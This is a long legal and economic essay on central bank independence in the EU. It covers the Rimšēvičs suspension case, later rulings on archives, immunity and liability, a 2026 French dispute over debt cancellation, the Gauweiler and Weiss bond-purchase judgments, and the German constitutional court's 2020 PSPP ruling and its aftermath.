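Ilmārs Rimšēvičs was governor of the Bank of Latvia. Parliament had re-appointed him in 2013 for a six-year term that was due to end on 21 December 2019. On 15 February 2018 Latvia's Anti-Corruption Office, the KNAB, opened an investigation into whether he had solicited and accepted a bribe. Two days later its officers arrested him. According to Kokott (2018), in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott delivered on 19 December 2018*, they suspected him of peddling influence in favour of a Latvian bank, Trasta Komercbanka. (An advocate general advises the Court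 of Justice before it rules.)

On 19 February the KNAB released him on payment of a surety, which he would forfeit if he broke the conditions. It also banned him from performing his duties as governor, approaching certain people and leaving the country without permission. The bans were to last for the whole preliminary investigation unless amended or annulled. On 27 February a judge in Riga dismissed his complaint against two of them.

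Latvia's central bank law set a stricter condition for dismissal than Article 14.2, allowing parliament to dismiss a governor for serious misconduct only after a conviction had taken effect. But an investigator had kept the governor out of his office with what amounted to a bail condition.

Rimšēvičs sued Latvia in the Court of Justice on 16 March, and the ECB followed on 3 April. These were the first cases under Article 14.2, and the Court expedited them. Rimšēvičs remained suspended, but in July the Court's Vice-President ordered Latvia to let him name a substitute to sit on the Governing Council, which the ban had prevented.

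In its judgment of 26 February 2019 in Rimšēvičs v Latvia and ECB v Latvia (C-202/18 and C-238/18), the Court first considered whether suspending a governor counts as relieving them from office. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019), reports that it does, even if the suspension is temporary. Under a narrower reading, a government could have avoided the rule by suspending a governor for the rest of their term instead of formally dismissing them.

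The remedy was a harder question. EU courts normally annul only acts of EU bodies. If a state breaks EU law, the Court declares the breach and leaves the state to put it right. Kokott pointed out that after a declaration, Rimšēvičs would have had to wait for Latvia to lift the ban, whereas an annulment would let him return to work immediately. Both he and the ECB had asked only for a declaration.

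The Court nevertheless annulled the ban. It held that Article 14.2 is an exception to the usual division of work between national and EU courts, meant to let the Court annul a national decision. The exception exists because governors have two roles. Their states appoint them as national officials, but they also act within the ESCB, and those from euro countries sit on the Governing Council of the ECB, an EU institution. A state that removes its governor therefore also changes the membership of an EU body.

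The ECB wanted the Court to find a breach because no independent court had convicted Rimšēvičs, unless exceptional circumstances justified his removal. The Court set a lower standard of evidence. A state does not need a conviction, but it does need "sufficient indications" that the governor has engaged in serious misconduct capable of justifying the measure. The Court also accepted that a state may have to suspend a governor during an investigation, for example to stop him from obstructing it.

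Latvia failed even this test. It supplied no evidence of bribery in its written submissions. At the hearing in September 2018, the Court gave Latvia eight days to send the documents on which the KNAB had based its decision. Latvia sent the charging decision and 43 other documents, but the Court found nothing in them that could support the accusations. It annulled only the part of the KNAB's decision that stopped Rimšēvičs from working as governor, and the criminal case continued.

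He went back to work and served out his term. In December 2023 a Latvian court convicted him of taking bribes and sentenced him to six years in prison. He denied the charges and appealed.

### Does this protect suspects?

A critic could say that the Court put a man who was later found guilty of corruption back on the Governing Council for ten months. He was accused of doing favours for a bank, and the Governing Council also takes decisions on bank supervision. Few other officials could get a court in another country to lift their suspension while prosecutors prepared a trial.

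This concern has some merit. Latvia's code of criminal procedure keeps investigation files secret, and prosecutors anywhere are reluctant to show a suspect their evidence early. An honest investigator with a good case might lose under Article 14.2 because presenting the best evidence would expose a witness.

But the conviction does not show that the Court was wrong in 2019. The judges had to decide on the evidence Latvia gave them, and Latvia had more than seven months between the suspension and its last set of documents to provide it. The standard was also fairly low. With some credible evidence of a bribe, Latvia could have kept the governor suspended without waiting for a trial. The ruling did not interfere with the rest of the investigation, as the later conviction shows.

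Letting an accusation suffice would be worse for any independent body, because a government with a cooperative prosecutor could then remove any governor it disliked, without penalty, a week before an important vote. The rule is useful even if this did not happen in Latvia, where the law kept ministers out of the KNAB's criminal investigations.

A better criticism is that the test may be too weak. A state that brings no evidence will fail it, but a government might produce "sufficient indications" by forging a bank transfer or pressuring a witness. The Court does not try the criminal case, so it has limited means to detect this. The procedure is also slow. Even though his case was expedited, Rimšēvičs spent just over a year out of office before he won.

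### Archives, immunity and money

Three later cases dealt with other ways in which a state can put pressure on its central bank.

In July 2016 Slovenian police searched the country's central bank and took documents and files from the governor's computers. They were investigating how officials, including the governor, had handled a bank's restructuring in 2013. In Commission v Slovenia (C-316/19), the Court held in December 2020 that the EU's archives are inviolable and that they include documents a national central bank holds for its ESCB tasks. Slovenia should have obtained the ECB's agreement before seizing those documents, or the Court's authorisation if the ECB refused. The ruling gives the ECB a say in how national investigators get the documents, but the ECB must cooperate with them.

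LR Ģenerālprokuratūra (C-3/20) arose from Rimšēvičs's trial, when the judge asked whether he had immunity. The Court ruled in November 2021 that governors have immunity from legal proceedings for what they do in their official capacity as members of an ECB body, such as voting on interest rates, and that they keep it after leaving office. The ECB can waive the immunity, and must do so if this would not harm the EU's interests. This answers much of the worry about suspects, because bribe-taking, fraud and money laundering are not official acts and governors can still be tried for them in the ordinary criminal courts.

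Banka Slovenije (C-45/21) concerned a law that made Slovenia's central bank liable to investors whose shares and bonds it had cancelled during bank rescues in 2013 and 2014. The Court ruled in September 2022 that a state may make its central bank compensate such investors from its own funds if the bank seriously breached its duty of care. But the Slovenian scheme would have taken the bank's profits, then up to half of its general reserves, and then made it borrow from the state, which would have left it poorly placed to refuse government requests. The Court held that Article 130 prohibits a liability financed in this way if it is large enough to impair the bank's ability to do its job.

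### France's dispute over its central bank

France could produce the next case. In August 2026, Mélenchon's proposal to cancel the bonds that the Banque de France holds entered the presidential race, with support from the banker Matthieu Pigasse, according to Euronews' *Can French debt really be cancelled?* (2026). Mélenchon puts the bonds at €636 billion, or 18% of the public debt, while the government puts them at €884 billion, or a quarter, according to Hessoun's *Dette publique* (2026). By October, the government was paying between 4.86% and 5% to borrow for ten years and was struggling to bring its deficit down from 5.4% to 5% of GDP.

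Emmanuel Moulin, the governor of the Banque de France, called Mélenchon's debt cancellation proposal "illegal, dangerous and useless" in an interview on 11 September, reported in RTL's *Illégale, dangereuse et inutile* (2026). Mélenchon replied that Moulin was lying. Lagarde also rejected the proposal. Article 123 TFEU prohibits the ECB from cancelling government debt it has bought, according to Euronews' *ECB chief Christine Lagarde rejects Mélenchon's debt cancellation proposal* (2026).

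Article 123 does not mention cancellation, so Mélenchon's lawyers could argue that forgiving a debt is neither a loan to the government nor a direct purchase of its bonds. The ECB reasons in its Convergence Report that if a central bank may not lend money to a government, it certainly may not give it money that never has to be repaid. This seems the better reading, because otherwise a central bank could evade the ban by buying a bond from an investor and then cancelling it.

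A French president could not order the cancellation either. Article 130 forbids Moulin from taking such an order, and Article 14.3 of the ESCB Statute requires the Banque de France to follow the ECB's guidelines and instructions. A president who wanted to go ahead would have to replace Moulin as governor or intimidate him.

On 5 October Moulin told the *Financial Times* that rising interest rates could gradually strangle France if it did not act on its deficit. Mélenchon replied on X the next day, as quoted in *Pourquoi Jean-Luc Mélenchon accuse le directeur de la Banque de France* (Chauvin, 2026). He accused Moulin, a former aide to President Macron, of taking sides against his own country abroad and of implicitly inviting speculators to punish France for Mélenchon's proposals. He called this "an act of treason", said that no time limit would apply in 2027, and promised that Moulin would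 face prosecution.

Moulin replied that he would not let himself be intimidated and, according to the headline of RTL's *L'Amérique de Trump* (2026), likened the threat to Trump's America. He continued to speak publicly, and on 14 October he urged France's politicians to take responsibility for getting a budget adopted, according to Boursorama's *Budget* (2026). Mélenchon's threat remains a campaign promise, which he could try to carry out only if he won in 2027.

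### What Article 14.2 would do for Moulin

Suppose he wins and a prosecutor opens a case against Moulin over the interview. Article 14.2 would not yet apply, because an investigation or a charge does not relieve a governor from office. The Court also said in the Latvian case that it would not interfere with criminal investigations. The prosecutor would still have to persuade French judges that a newspaper interview about the deficit was a criminal offence.

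Moulin would have other defences at this stage. He could claim immunity, but under the Latvian ruling it covers only what he does in his official capacity as a member of an ECB body. A warning about French public finances might instead count as the work of a national governor, and it is uncertain how the Court would rule. The Commission could also take France to court under Article 130, arguing that the government was trying to influence a member of the Governing Council. The Commission would have unusually good evidence, since Mélenchon announced his intentions in public.

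Article 14.2 would apply once the French authorities stopped Moulin from working. After the Latvian case, it would not matter whether they dismissed him, suspended him or banned him from his office as a condition of bail. He would have two months to bring a case before the Court of Justice, and the Governing Council could bring one even if he did not.

France would then have to show that he no longer met the conditions for the job or was guilty of serious misconduct. The word "treason" would not settle the matter, because French law cannot define misconduct for this purpose. In the Latvian case, the judges asked whether there was any evidence that the governor had done what the KNAB alleged. Moulin's interview is public, so here they would ask whether it is serious misconduct for a governor to warn in public about his country's debt. They seem unlikely to find that it is, because governors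 do this regularly, and few could speak about public finances if it were grounds for dismissal.

The Court would therefore probably annul the measure, and Moulin could return to work at once. But if the ruling took as long as it did for Rimšēvičs, France would have gone a year without its governor in post. Moulin could ask for interim measures in the meantime, although in 2018 these gave Latvia's central bank a substitute on the Governing Council without giving the governor his job back. While Moulin was out of office, the government might find the acting head of the Banque de France more cooperative, but that person would still be bound by Article 130 and could not cancel the bonds alone.

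A conviction would be harder to deal with, because the Court of Justice does not decide whether a governor is guilty of a crime under national law, and annulling his dismissal would not free Moulin from prison. He would have to rely on his immunity, if he had any, and on the independence of the French courts.

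## What did the Court of Justice decide in Gauweiler and Weiss?

The claimants in Gauweiler and Weiss argued that the ECB had exceeded its powers, first by promising in 2012 to buy the bonds of governments in trouble and then by buying government bonds on a huge scale from 2015. They did not claim that any government had instructed it to do so. The cases therefore test the limits of the ECB's independence, unlike the threats to independence when Latvia kept a governor out of his office and Mélenchon promised to prosecute one.

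The first claimants included the conservative German member of parliament Peter Gauweiler, a group with more than 11,000 signatories, and the Left party's parliamentary group. Private citizens can rarely sue the ECB in Luxembourg, so the claimants complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that their own government and parliament had failed to act against the bank. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Gauweiler and Others* (2015) sets out their arguments that the ECB's plan was ultra vires (beyond the powers the treaties had given it), broke the ban on monetary financing, and violated the principle of democracy in the German constitution.

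The Court of Justice held, as it had in the anti-fraud case, that the ECB's independence under Article 130 does not exempt it from judicial review. The ECB cannot validly adopt a programme that falls outside monetary policy, even if it acts independently, and the Court decides what counts as monetary policy.

### How a central bank buys government bonds

A government sells new bonds on the primary market, mostly to banks and investment funds, which can resell them to other investors on the secondary market. Article 123 TFEU prohibits central banks from buying government bonds on the primary market, but not on the secondary market.

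Suppose a bond will pay its holder €103 in a year. An investor who buys it for €100 earns 3%. If large purchases by the central bank push the price up to €101, the next buyer earns just under 2%. The government still owes €103 on that bond, but it can now sell new bonds at close to the lower rate. Banks' borrowing costs tend to follow those of their government, so loans to firms and households get cheaper too.

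The same purchase thus loosens credit, a normal aim of monetary policy, and helps the government borrow. Nobody can separate the two effects, so the judges needed another way to tell a lawful programme from an unlawful one.

### The two programmes

In the summer of 2012, investors were charging several euro countries, including Spain and Italy, very high interest. The ECB thought part of that interest compensated them for the risk that the euro would break up. In July its president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. On 6 September the bank announced the terms of a new programme, Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), in a press release. The ECB would buy the bonds of countries that had accepted a rescue programme and its conditions, with no upper limit set in advance. It would also withdraw an equal amount of money from the banking system.

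The ECB has never bought a bond under this programme. In *Consistency and Coherence in Adjudicating the ECB's Unconventional Monetary Policy*, Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük (2021) write that the announcement alone calmed the markets and lowered governments' borrowing costs to levels they could afford.

The second programme, the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), dealt with inflation that was too low. In the decision setting it up, reproduced in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Heinrich Weiss and Others v Bundesregierung and Others* (2018), the ECB explained that interest rates had reached their lower bound and that buying private assets had not helped enough. The bank therefore turned to government bonds.

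| | OMT | PSPP |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | September 2012 | January 2015 |
| Stated aim | Make the ECB's interest rates work in every euro country | Bring inflation back to just below 2% |
| Whose bonds | Countries in a rescue programme that could borrow from investors again | Euro countries generally, subject to a minimum credit rating |
| Remaining life of the bonds | Mainly 1 to 3 years | 1 to 30 years |
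| Limits on amount | None in advance | Monthly totals, and a third of each bond issue and of each issuer's eligible debt |
| Net purchases | None | €2.55 trillion by June 2021 |

The ECB's *FAQ on the public sector purchase programme* (2023) gives monthly figures for the wider asset purchase programme, of which the PSPP was by far the largest part. Net purchases ran at €60 billion a month from March 2015, rose to €80 billion in April 2016 and fell in stages to €15 billion by late 2018. They stopped for most of 2019, resumed that November and ended on 1 July 2022. The monthly amounts add up to about €3.4 trillion. Since July 2023 the central banks have not replaced maturing bonds.

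The ECB divided the purchases among countries roughly according to their shares in its capital. Each national central bank bought only its own government's bonds. The national central banks made 90% of the purchases, and the ECB made the rest.

The central banks could at first hold no more than 25% of any one bond issue. The ECB's *Increase in PSPP issue share limit enlarges purchasable universe* (2015) announced a rise to 33%, unless that would give them a blocking minority. Many government bonds have clauses that let a large majority of holders accept a write-down on behalf of everyone. With a big enough stake, the central banks would decide the vote and have to either veto a struggling country's debt relief or agree to forgive part of what it owed them.

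The Governing Council set the limit at 25% and raised it to 33% six months after purchases began. Neither figure appears in a treaty article. This mattered because the Court relied on such limits to find the programme lawful.

### Gauweiler: was the plan monetary policy?

In January 2014 the German court referred questions to the Court of Justice for the first time. It asked whether the OMT plan went beyond monetary policy into economic policy, which the treaties leave mainly to the member states. It suspected so because the ECB would buy only selected countries' bonds, would tie its purchases to rescue conditions, and might do the rescue fund's job or undermine the fund's terms.

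Eight governments, the European Parliament, the Commission and the ECB argued that the Court should not answer some or all of the questions. Several said that a press release had no legal effects to review. The Court disagreed, noting that German law allows people to sue before a threatened harm occurs. This was sensible, because the ECB had moved the markets with an announcement. If announcements were exempt from review, no judge would have reviewed the ECB's most powerful act of the debt crisis.

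The treaties state the objectives of monetary policy and list its instruments, but they do not define it. The Court therefore looked mainly at the programme's objective, and then at the instrument it used.

The ECB said it aimed to keep monetary policy "single" and ensure it reached the whole euro area. When the ECB cuts interest rates, it expects loans to become cheaper everywhere. In 2012 this was not happening in some countries, because investors' fear of a break-up kept credit expensive there regardless of the ECB's actions. The Court accepted that a central bank cannot keep prices stable in a part of its territory where it cannot influence credit, so restoring that influence belonged to monetary policy. The tool was also an ordinary one that the ESCB Statute expressly allows.

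The plan would also help to hold the euro area together, which the Court regards as economic policy, but an indirect effect of that kind does not turn a monetary policy measure into an economic policy one. In Pringle, the Court had treated bond purchases by the rescue fund as economic policy. The ECB could make the same purchases as monetary policy because it had a different aim.

The rescue conditions did not count against the ECB either. The ECB had itself chosen to require them so that cheap borrowing would not tempt governments to abandon promised reforms. Even if a government complied, the ECB would buy its bonds only if monetary policy was also disrupted.

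The Court took the aim of the bond purchases from the ECB's press release. A test based on aims is easy to manipulate if judges take the aim from the body under review, because no central bank will announce that it's buying bonds to finance a government. Much therefore depends on the next stage, when the Court checks whether the facts support the stated aim.

### Proportionality and manifest error

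A programme that counts as monetary policy must still be proportionate, meaning that it is suitable for its aim and goes no further than the aim requires. The Court also considered whether the programme's disadvantages were out of proportion to that aim.

The Court of Justice held that the ECB must have broad discretion, because it has to make technical choices, forecasts and complex assessments. The court would intervene only if the ECB had made a manifest error of assessment, which in practice means a mistake that judges can see without choosing between rival economic theories. The German court had pointed out that experts disputed the ECB's diagnosis. The Court of Justice replied that monetary policy is usually controversial, and that it could require only a careful and accurate analysis from the ECB.

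In return, the ECB had a procedural duty to examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially, and to give reasons that let people understand the decision and let the Court review it. It did not have to discuss every point. The press release, read with draft legal texts from the meeting that approved it, was enough to meet the duty to give reasons.

On suitability, the Court found it reasonable to expect that bond purchases would dispel unjustified fears of a break-up and so lower interest rates. Nobody in the case had disputed the ECB's statement that the announcement alone had done this.

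On necessity, the judges pointed to the programme's limits. The ECB would buy only short-term bonds from a few countries, buy no more than it needed, and stop once it met its aim. The judges excused the lack of a fixed ceiling because announcing one might have made the programme less effective. Investors who know a central bank's limit can bet on when it will be reached.

The Court dealt with the balance of advantages and disadvantages in one sentence, saying that the ECB had weighed the interests involved. It did not name those interests or describe how the ECB had weighed them, so German savers, for instance, had reason to ask whether anyone had considered theirs.

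### The safeguards against monetary financing

The German court's other questions concerned Article 123. The Court of Justice agreed that buying bonds on the secondary market could break the ban if it had the same effect as buying them directly from the government. This would happen if banks at a government auction knew for certain that the central bank would buy the bonds from them soon afterwards, on terms that made the banks mere intermediaries.

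The ECB therefore needed safeguards. It told the Court that it would wait a minimum period after a bond was issued before buying it, and would not announce its purchases or their size in advance. A bank bidding at the auction would then have to value the bond without a guaranteed buyer.

The ECB made both promises during the proceedings, partly through draft legal acts that it showed the judges. Neither appears in the press release of September 2012. The claimants lost, but their suit made the bank commit itself to rules that it had not published before.

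The programme also must not weaken governments' incentive to keep their budgets sound. The Court found that the rescue conditions, the ECB's freedom to sell the bonds at any time, and the exclusion of countries that could not borrow from the markets at all protected this incentive well enough. It accepted that the ECB might lose money, as any central bank that trades in the markets can.

The Court upheld the plan on 16 June 2015. A year later the German court accepted the ruling, though it said it had "serious objections".

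### Weiss: the same test for a much larger programme

By then the PSPP was running, and another group of claimants had challenged it in the German court. They included Gauweiler again, the businessman Heinrich Weiss, and the economist Bernd Lucke, who had co-founded the party Alternative for Germany. In July 2017 the German court referred this case to the Court of Justice too.

The new programme, the PSPP, was harder to defend as a limited measure. Wathelet (2018) noted in *Opinion of Advocate General Wathelet* that the ECB never carried out the plan at issue in the earlier case, while the PSPP had been operating for more than three years. The central banks had bought €1,534.8 billion of bonds under it by 12 May 2017, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The ECB's PSPP programme for the purchase of government bonds* (2018). The PSPP also came without rescue conditions.

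The Court again began with the aim. The treaties refer to price stability without giving a number, and the ECB had chosen inflation "below, but close to, 2%". The judges saw no manifest error in that choice, so they left the bank free to define its objective in figures as well as pursue it.

The German court argued that the programme's economic effects were too large and too predictable to be called indirect. The Court of Justice answered that a central bank can change inflation only by affecting the real economy. If the ECB had to avoid every economic effect it could foresee and was willing to accept, it could hardly act, especially when prices were at risk of falling.

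This describes monetary policy correctly, but it leaves the word "indirect" with very little meaning. In its own decision, the ECB describes cheaper borrowing leading to more consumption and investment, and "ultimately" to higher inflation, so the economic effects come first and inflation follows from them. Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük argue that if direct and indirect effects have their ordinary meaning, the Court decided the two cases inconsistently. They also think that applying this ordinary meaning properly would stop the ECB from setting the limits of its own mandate.

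The Court assessed proportionality in Weiss much as it had in Gauweiler. The ECB had published economic analysis, interest rates could go no lower, and it had already tried buying private assets. The Court saw no sign that a smaller or shorter programme would have worked as well and as quickly. It now counted in the ECB's favour that the PSPP covered all countries and did not serve the needs of particular ones. In Gauweiler it had accepted a selective programme because the problem lay in selected countries. The two positions are compatible, since each design suited its aim, but they leave a challenger little to attack in the choice of countries.

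Article 123 was more difficult. The ECB had told the Court in 2014 that it would not announce volumes in advance, but from 2015 it announced monthly totals for its purchases, so everyone knew it would buy a great many government bonds. The Court distinguished this general knowledge from certainty about a particular bond. A bank at an auction still could not be certain that the central banks would buy the bonds it was bidding for, because the central banks kept the waiting period secret, could vary their purchases and could hold only part of each issue.

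The limits per issue and per issuer also meant that private investors had to hold most of a government's bonds. These limits, the credit rating requirement, the monthly cap and the division of purchases by capital shares were among the reasons the Court found that governments still had reason to keep their budgets in order. No finance minister could assume that the programme would continue. The Court also allowed the central banks to hold bonds until they fell due, and to buy bonds at prices so high that the holder was sure to lose money.

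The ruling came on 11 December 2018, less than three weeks before the first round of net purchases ended. By then, the asset purchase programme had reached about €2.6 trillion. Any court would find it hard to ignore that a ruling against the ECB would come too late to prevent the purchases, and that unwinding them could disrupt the bond markets.

### How a new programme would fare

Imagine that in 2028 euro area inflation falls to 0.5% and the ECB has already cut interest rates to zero. The Governing Council decides to buy €30 billion of government bonds a month for a year. It divides the purchases among countries according to their central banks' shares in the ECB's capital, limits them to a third of each bond issue, and publishes an analysis showing that other measures would be too weak.

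The Court would first accept that raising inflation towards 2% is a monetary aim and that buying bonds is a permitted tool. It would then check the ECB's analysis for manifest error. Disagreement among economists about how much the purchases would raise inflation would not prove one. The limits in time and amount would help to show that the ECB was not going further than necessary. The ECB would also have to show that it had considered the disadvantages, such as possible losses for the national central banks, although judging by the Court's past decisions, a brief account would be enough.

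The safeguards stop banks and governments from relying on central bank purchases. Suppose Italy issues €10 billion of new ten-year bonds and a bank buys €100 million of them. The central banks may eventually hold up to €3.3 billion of the issue, but this bank does not know whether they will buy its share, when, or at what price, so it has to be willing to keep the bonds. Italy's finance minister also cannot plan on the programme lasting beyond the year. With these safeguards, the ECB would very probably win a legal challenge.

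The European Central Bank would lose in court if it promised to buy 90% of every new Italian government bond a week after the auction at a fixed profit to the seller, because that would amount to buying the bonds directly from the government.

Suppose that governments need money to rearm and the ECB, wanting to help, adopts the original programme with the original wording. If inflation is already 4%, the programme should fail in court, because the judges can see that inflation is not too low without needing a theory of their own.

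A more careful ECB could copy the reasoning behind OMT instead. It could say that fear of war was making investors demand excessive interest from countries near the front, and that its own interest rates no longer had their usual effect there. This might well be true, but no one can observe how much of a country's interest rate is excessive, so the Court would have to rely largely on the ECB's estimate. Manifest-error review can therefore stop a bad pretext much more easily than a plausible one.

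### How closely should judges review an independent body?

The Court of Justice's case for light review starts from judges' lack of expertise. They cannot run a central bank's models or tell which of two respectable forecasts is right. If they tried, they would replace the judgement of one unelected body with that of another that knows less about the subject. The treaties also deliberately gave these decisions to the ECB. Close review could let anyone who disliked an interest-rate decision reopen it in court, and a government that could not give the bank orders might encourage such cases.

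The German court, by contrast, sees the ECB's independence as a reason for stricter review. Voters cannot remove the Governing Council, and their parliaments cannot overrule it. The court considers this compatible with democracy only if the bank's mandate is narrow and courts review its limits thoroughly. It argues that light review lets the ECB expand its own powers by describing whatever it wants to do as monetary policy.

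The comparison with the European Commission supports the German side. The Court often gives the Commission broad discretion on technical matters too, but the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission, and lawmakers can take back powers they have delegated to it. Doing either to the ECB would require amending the treaties, so if judges also defer to the ECB, very little outside control is left.

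Complexity does not always make EU judges defer. In 2018 six French banking groups won technical cases in the General Court over how the ECB, as their supervisor, treated certain savings deposits. The court found that the ECB had not examined the deposits' particular features in enough detail. Judges can check supervisory decisions against detailed legislation, but in monetary policy they have little more than the words "price stability".

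The two sides are partly talking about different questions. Whether bond purchases will raise inflation is a question for economists, and light review is appropriate there. Where monetary policy ends depends on what the member states agreed to in the treaties, and the ECB has no special expertise in that. The Court relied too heavily on the ECB's stated aim in answering the second question.

In Weiss, the Court took almost all its economic evidence from the ECB. It could have asked for more without becoming an economic adviser. Judges can ask which alternatives a bank considered, who would bear the costs and whether it looked at any outside evidence, and can send a decision back if the answers are missing. An AI overseer that blocked a system's release on the basis of a forecast would raise the same problem. Judges could seldom repeat the overseer's tests, but they could check that it had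 considered the evidence against its decision.

Under stricter review, every further question the judges ask gives an independent body's opponents another ground to sue. But a body that wins easily in court may not convince the people who brought the case or the national judges who have to apply the ruling.

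## What happened when Germany's constitutional court rejected the Weiss ruling?

On 5 May 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected the Weiss ruling, which it had requested from the Court of Justice. By seven votes to one, the judges held that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers when it found the bond programme proportionate. They concluded that this part of the ruling did not bind Germany and that the ECB had overstepped its mandate. The German court had claimed since the 1990s that it could declare an EU act ultra vires, and it first did so in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020).

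### How a voter can challenge a central bank

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, gives citizens the right to elect the national parliament, the Bundestag. The court interprets this right as also entitling voters to live under public authority they can influence, because a vote means little if parliament has given away everything important. The Bundestag transferred certain powers when it approved the EU treaties. If an EU body takes others, Germans become subject to decisions that nobody they elected agreed to.

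A constitutional complaint can be brought only against German public authorities, so the complainants, as in Gauweiler, accused the German government and the Bundestag of failing to act. One of the four complaints came from 1,734 people. The judges rejected the complaints about the Bundesbank's inaction because only constitutional bodies, such as the government and parliament, owe voters a duty to monitor the EU.

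Almost any adult German can use this route, but the court reviews only whether voters kept democratic influence over the decision, not whether the majority decided wisely.

### Ultra vires review and identity review

In an ultra vires review, the court considers whether an EU body has exceeded the powers that the member states gave it. The court finds a violation only if the excess is manifest and shifts power from the states to the EU in a structurally significant way. A shift is generally structurally significant if the EU would have needed a treaty amendment to do the same thing lawfully.

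Identity review protects the principles in the Basic Law that cannot be amended, such as human dignity and democracy. For example, the Bundestag must keep control of essential taxes and spending. An EU act can fail this test even if the treaties allow it, because German politicians had no authority to agree to such a treaty.

The judges admit that national courts could undermine EU law if they all readily struck down EU acts. But if no national court ever checked those acts, they argue, EU institutions could in effect amend the treaties by reinterpreting them. They therefore promise restraint by allowing the Court of Justice a margin of error. The German court must accept a ruling even when there are weighty arguments against it, unless the ruling is "objectively arbitrary".

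How much restraint this produces depends on the meaning of "manifest". For the German court, an excess of power can be manifest even if it takes meticulous legal reasoning to find, and even if other lawyers disagree. When the Court of Justice looks for a manifest error by the ECB, it means something much closer to an obvious mistake.

### Why the judges called Weiss "not comprehensible"

German lawyers treat weighing harm against benefit as a separate third step of the proportionality test, after suitability and necessity. The German judges thought the Court of Justice had skipped most of this step in Weiss. The Court of Justice discussed the risk that the central banks would lose money on their bonds, but not the programme's effects on savers, house prices or government budgets.

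The gap mattered because a programme of more than €2 trillion also affects economic policy, which is mainly the responsibility of the member states. The Court of Justice had interpreted "monetary policy" broadly, and the Federal Constitutional Court expected a serious proportionality test to compensate. Without one, it reasoned, the ECB could decide the extent of its own powers.

The judges added that the Court of Justice looks at actual effects in almost every other field. If a state restricts imports, for example, the Court asks for statistics or other evidence that the restriction works and that a milder one would not.

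They argued that a vague mandate might even endanger the ECB's independence, because politicians and lobbyists have more reason to press the bank for favours when it has more influence over economic policy.

This reasoning fits poorly with the text of Article 5 TEU, which says that the principle of conferral governs the limits of the EU's powers and proportionality governs their use. A badly weighed decision would then be a misuse of a power the ECB has, not evidence that it lacks the power. The German judges could answer that, in both Gauweiler and Weiss, the Court of Justice itself made proportionality a condition for valid bond purchases.

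The German court's procedure is harder to defend. Giegerich (2021), in *All's well that ends well*, points out that it never sent the Court of Justice a second set of questions, which would have let that court fill the gap in its reasoning. I think the German judges were right that the Court of Justice was too trusting in Weiss. But the ruling's thin reasoning did not make it arbitrary, and the German judges' own standard required them to accept rulings they thought wrong.

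### What the ECB had left out

Having set Weiss aside, the judges examined the ECB's decisions themselves. They found the claims that inflation was too low and that no milder tool would do, but no forecast of the side effects and no attempt to weigh them. The court's press release, the Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), lists effects that the ECB should have considered:

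- Governments could borrow much more cheaply, which might weaken their reasons to keep budgets sound.
- Banks could pass risky government bonds to the central banks and improve their own credit ratings.
- Savers lost income, and the programme also affected tenants, property owners, shareholders and people with insurance policies.
- Low interest rates kept companies alive that would otherwise have failed.
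- The central banks might become dependent on governments if they could no longer stop buying without endangering the currency union.

The judges said they could not tell whether these harms outweighed the benefits until the ECB showed its reasoning. The breach they found was the ECB's failure to assess and explain that balance.

The German judges also found no manifest breach of the monetary financing ban. They doubted several of the safeguards, partly because the Court of Justice had not checked whether the ECB used them in practice. They also regretted that the ECB had no binding plan for ending the programme. But they accepted that the 33% limit and the rule dividing purchases by each national central bank's share of the ECB's capital had kept the central banks from favouring particular countries or becoming any state's majority creditor.

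The programme passed the court's constitutional identity review because each national central bank bore any losses on its own government's bonds. Sharing those losses afterwards would have been unconstitutional, since German taxpayers might have had to replenish the Bundesbank's capital because of decisions made outside Germany.

### The three-month limit

The court ordered the German government and the Bundestag to work towards a proportionality assessment by the ECB, for example by telling the bank their legal view, and to keep monitoring the programme.

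After a transition of at most three months, the Bundesbank had to stop buying bonds under the programme and plan the gradual sale of those it held. It could continue only if the ECB's Governing Council adopted a new decision showing, with comprehensible reasons, that the programme's monetary aims were not disproportionate to its economic and fiscal effects. The judges said the ruling did not cover the ECB's pandemic measures, which had begun that spring.

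If the Bundesbank had stopped buying bonds, German debt would have lost its main official buyer. The ECB could have sued the Bundesbank at the EU Court of Justice for disobeying the treaties. Bundesbank officials would then have faced an order from the EU court to buy bonds and an order from the German court to stop.

### How the ECB gave its reasons

The EU institutions conceded nothing in public. On the day of the judgment, the ECB (2020) said that it took note and remained committed to its mandate. Three days later, the Court of Justice of the European Union reiterated in its *Statement Following The Judgment Of The German Constitutional Court* (2020) that only it may rule that an EU institution has broken EU law. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that the final word on EU law "is always spoken in Luxembourg". According to Agence Europe's *Eurogroup recalls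 independence of monetary institute*, Lagarde said the ECB was independent and accountable to the European Parliament.

The ECB had given the German judges written information during the case but stayed away from their hearing in July 2019. If it now justified itself to them, courts in the other 18 euro countries could demand the same, but if it said nothing, the Bundesbank might have to stop taking part in the bond purchases.

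The ECB gave its reasons in the routine account of a regular meeting. On 3 and 4 June 2020, the Governing Council discussed the benefits and drawbacks of bond purchases, including the danger that governments' financing needs would come to dominate monetary policy. The members broadly agreed that the benefits clearly outweighed the side effects, and decided to continue the purchases. The ECB published the account, *Meeting of 3-4 June 2020* (2020), on 25 June. Business Recorder's *Hitting back at German court challenge, ECB defends bond buys* called it an "indirect response" to the German judges.

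The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 29 April 2021* (2021) gives the rest of the chronology. The Bundesbank, which belongs to the same system of central banks as the ECB, asked the Governing Council to share its reasoning. On 24 June the Council allowed the Bundesbank to pass confidential papers to the German government, which could show them to the Bundestag. The finance ministry received them on 26 June and forwarded eight documents the same day, with a letter concluding that the ECB had done what the judgment required.

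Members of the Bundestag could read the papers in its Secret Records Office that weekend. On 2 July a broad majority voted that the ECB had met the requirements. The far-right Alternative for Germany voted against and the Left party abstained. Four members of other parties also objected in written statements, partly because the documents were in English and some were classified. On 3 August, two days before the three months ran out, the Bundesbank confirmed in a letter that it would keep buying.

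The ECB never sent the German court a reply to its judgment, though it plainly produced the reasoning that the judges had demanded. Not replying had some value, even if it may look like a diplomatic fiction, because no other national court can cite a precedent in which the ECB accepted a national court's orders.

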